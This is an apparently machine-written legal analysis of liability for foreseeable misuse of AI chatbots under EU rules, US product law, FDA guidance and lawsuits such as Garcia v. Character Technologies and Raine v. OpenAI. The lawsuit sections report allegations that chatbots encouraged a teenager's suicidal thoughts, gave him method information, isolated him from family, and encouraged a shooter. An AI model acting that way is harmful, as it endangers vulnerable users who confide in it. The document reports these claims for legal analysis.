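Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, which the Commission published for comment in May 2026, addresses general-purpose systems. Regulators would look at everything the provider says about a system, including its contracts, usage policy and advertising. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies especially to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

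An exclusion in the terms of service doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. For example, a chatbot would count as high-risk if its terms forbid screening job applicants but its website shows a recruiter using it to compare CVs. If the provider removed that example and stated the limit clearly everywhere, the chatbot could probably stay out of the class, even if some recruiters ignored the limit.

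Paragraph 12 of the draft treats a foreseeable use as intended when the provider hasn't excluded it. Providers can reasonably object that the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and that paragraph 10 of the same draft distinguishes this from foreseeable misuse. The best reply is that a company offering help with everything has, in effect, stated a very wide intention.

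The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December 2026, so the wording could still change.

An amendment to the Act also postponed companies' duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's online briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated), one reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

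### The ban on undressing apps

The same amendment banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, "such as AI 'nudification' apps", according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned practices.

The ban clearly covers an app made to undress people in photographs. It could also cover a general image editor like Grok, because the summary describes the banned systems by what they generate, not by how providers advertise them. A provider whose editor complies with most requests to undress strangers would have a weak defence. An editor with good safeguards that someone occasionally gets past is a harder case, and regulators haven't yet had time to show how they will treat it.

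The ban does little about individual abusers, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate has to be dealt with under national criminal law or by the school.

### Paying for the harm in the EU

Fines go to the state, so an injured person needs a different law to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

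The directive settles an old dispute over whether software is a product by counting it as one, whether it runs on the user's computer or is supplied online. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This would protect a volunteer who publishes a model for free, but not a company that builds a paid service on it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which, according to the directive's introduction, includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the foreseeable behaviour of children. A pupil who tells a homework tool about self-harm seems to fit this description.

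The introduction also states that a maker can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A warning is relevant to how people will use a product, but it can't by itself make a defective product safe. This is much stricter than the draft AI Act guidelines, under which a clear and consistent exclusion can keep a system out of the high-risk class.

The maker owes the victim just as much when a third party also contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce the payment if the victim was partly at fault. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, which helps people who cannot examine a model themselves.

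But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. A job applicant wrongly rejected because of a misused scoring tool can't claim under it for the lost job, and neither can someone whom police wrongly arrest after a face search claim for the lost liberty. They have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or police conduct, and usually have to show that someone broke them.

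### Foreseeable misuse in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. In most states, a maker has to guard against a misuse only if the maker could reasonably foresee it.

The 1975 Maryland case *Moran v. Fabergé* shows how much foresight courts can expect from a manufacturer. A teenager poured Fabergé cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned her friend. Although Fabergé had not designed the cologne for this use, Maryland's highest court reinstated a verdict for the friend. It was enough that the company could foresee cologne ending up near a flame in somebody's home, even if it could not foresee this particular act, and had given no warning that the cologne could catch fire.

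This is close to the distinction between anticipating uses and predicting them. A chatbot company can anticipate that some people who confide in its product will be in danger, even if it can't predict which ones.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages, because a jury can divide responsibility between the user and the maker, as the Florida jury did in the Autopilot case.

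California also allows a maker to defend a design by proving that its benefits outweigh its risks. This defense matters for general-purpose systems because a function that one person misuses may help thousands of others.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Chatbot companies have argued that none of these rules apply to them. The first important test was a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in 2024. He had spent months talking to fictional companions on the app Character.AI.

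The company's lawyers argued that the suit attacked protected speech, that product law doesn't cover a service or intangible ideas, and that the company had no relevant legal duty to the boy (quoted in a George Mason University presentation, 2026). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from its alleged design defects (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). She also declined, at that stage, to accept that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

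The distinction between a product's design and the ideas the product conveys is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tender reply to a lonely teenager is content, but the company's training and instructions made such replies likely.

The judge also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders as defendants. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers helped bring the case, the claims against Google survived because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers. A supplier that knows what its customer is building therefore can't always treat responsibility for harm as "someone else's job."

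The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The case also wasn't really about misuse, since the boy was using the app for companionship, its intended purpose.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company.

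The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents argue that OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen this result of its design, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a defect. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.

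OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. To the extent that anything had, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" in a filing quoted by Futurism. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company also pointed out that he wasn't supposed to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent or get around its safeguards.

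Lawyers often list every possible defence in a first answer because they may lose any they leave out, so the five kinds of use in that sentence are not equally serious arguments. "Unauthorized" may well be accurate, if the terms forbade what Adam did, but "unforeseeable" looks very weak. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This supports the claim that the safeguards had some effect, but it also shows that OpenAI expected people in crisis to use the product, since it wouldn't otherwise have trained the chatbot to suggest help.

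OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. The company says Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without the necessary context. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died anyway, which is a much harder question than whether OpenAI could have foreseen the use.

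A jury hasn't yet had the chance to decide. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the suit with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until the courts assigned a judge. The Raines opposed this, while OpenAI supported it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

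### Service or product?

OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families couldn't sue under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Their negligence claims could survive, but they would need to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

California's courts haven't settled whether social media counts as a product. In March 2026, a jury there found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that the state should go further and treat such features as products. That would make sense for chatbots too, because the danger to a user doesn't depend on whether the software is a download or a website. The EU's directive has already dropped the distinction between the two.

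Other suits test how far OpenAI is responsible for harm to people who never used ChatGPT. One alleges that the chatbot played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. A federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

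OpenAI's position is better in the Florida case, at least on foresight. The company can foresee that some users will plan violence, but a useful warning requires knowing which ones, and a filter for such plans would produce mostly false alarms. Its position would be weaker if the conversations made the plan obvious and its reviewers had seen them.

Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI will face these claims even if the families lose on the product question.

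### Medical devices

American medical-device law, which has dealt with unintended uses for decades, largely leaves the choice of use to doctors and controls what the maker may claim. A doctor may use any legally marketed device for any condition, within a genuine relationship with the patient. For example, if the FDA has cleared software for finding strokes in adults, a radiologist could still use it on a 15-year-old's scan. If this was careless and harmed the patient, the radiologist or the hospital could face a malpractice claim.

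The maker can't promote the software for children without going back to the FDA. The agency determines a device's *intended use* from the maker's claims and other evidence of how the maker wants people to use it, so advertising a new use can make a lawful product unlawful. The maker may still send doctors sound scientific studies of an unapproved use, under guidance the FDA finalised in January 2025.

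Under FDA regulations since 2021, the agency also can't treat a use as intended just because the company knows doctors use its device that way. This rule is valuable because it lets a company study off-label use without risking a penalty for what it finds.

The system works much less well for chatbots. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on *clinical decision support*, software that helps to make medical decisions. Neither document creates a special rule for general chatbots, so the ordinary tests apply:

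- Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, without reference to a disease, isn't a medical device.
- Some decision support is also exempt, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis of its recommendations. A chatbot that advises patients can't use this exemption.
- Other software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

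The third test leaves the status of general chatbots unclear. Someone can describe a rash to ChatGPT and get a list of possible diseases, which looks a lot like diagnosis. But OpenAI states that even its dedicated health section is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA accepts that statement, the product stays outside device law however people use it, but the statement might not be enough if the FDA looks at the whole presentation, as the draft EU guidelines would.

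The freedom to use medical devices off-label depends partly on a doctor being liable for careless choices. People who consult a chatbot on their own have no such doctor.

### Would a duty to foresee more uses lead to more bans on paper?

All of these laws give companies a reason to think about uses they did not intend. But companies may leave most of this work to lawyers, because adding a line about a risky use to the usage policy is much cheaper than redesigning the product.

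The law already rewards providers in some cases for ruling out uses. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can keep a system out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses. Under Article 25, a provider that clearly prohibits turning its system into a high-risk one doesn't have to help a deployer who does so. A company can also use its terms against a dead user's family, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

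Longer lists of banned uses would harm honest people most. A hospital's lawyers will read the policy and stop a useful project, while a swindler will ignore it. Users who break the rules have a reason to hide it, so the provider learns less about the uses it most needs to test.

The opposing argument is that paper bans multiply only where courts and regulators accept them. Suppose people recovering from heart attacks use a fitness chatbot that was designed for healthy adults, and their injuries cost €400,000 a year. The company could spend €100,000 a year on a version that asks about heart disease and adapts its advice, which would prevent three-quarters of the injuries. Or it could add a line to its terms, for nothing, that hardly anyone reads. The company's yearly cost depends on how the courts treat that line:

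| What the company does | If the line shifts all liability to users | If the courts ignore the line |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the line only | €0 | €400,000 |
| Adds the line and redesigns | €100,000 | €200,000 |

The company has a financial reason to redesign only if the line doesn't work, in which case redesigning saves €200,000. The EU directive and California's rule on misuse both push companies towards that situation, so a duty to foresee should produce better designs there.

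However, if the law ignores the fine print, companies may actually block uses that they would otherwise forbid only on paper. Suppose the heart patients bring in only €150,000 a year but cost the company €200,000, even with the better design. Unless it could charge them more, the company would do best to shut them out. If the chatbot's advice is worth €1 million a year to those patients, that would be a bad result for nearly everyone. The company would still have reason to do it, because it pays for the harm but receives only a small part of the benefit.

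This seems to be the strongest form of the worry, and it applies most to uses that help people who can't pay much, such as speech practice with a smart speaker. It applies less to popular uses. For example, OpenAI responded to the demand for health advice by building a product for those users instead of shutting them out, despite the lawsuits. There is little direct evidence either way, because the European rules are new and the American cases are undecided.

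Lawmakers and courts could reduce the problem without giving up on foresight. California's comparison of benefits and risks lets a maker defend a function that helps far more people than it hurts, and the FDA's rule on knowledge lets a company investigate a use without being treated as promoting it. The exemption in Article 25 is harder to justify because it depends only on what the provider wrote. The EU could limit it to providers that also took reasonable steps to prevent the use, such as removing a function or closing the accounts of customers who openly broke the provider's rule.
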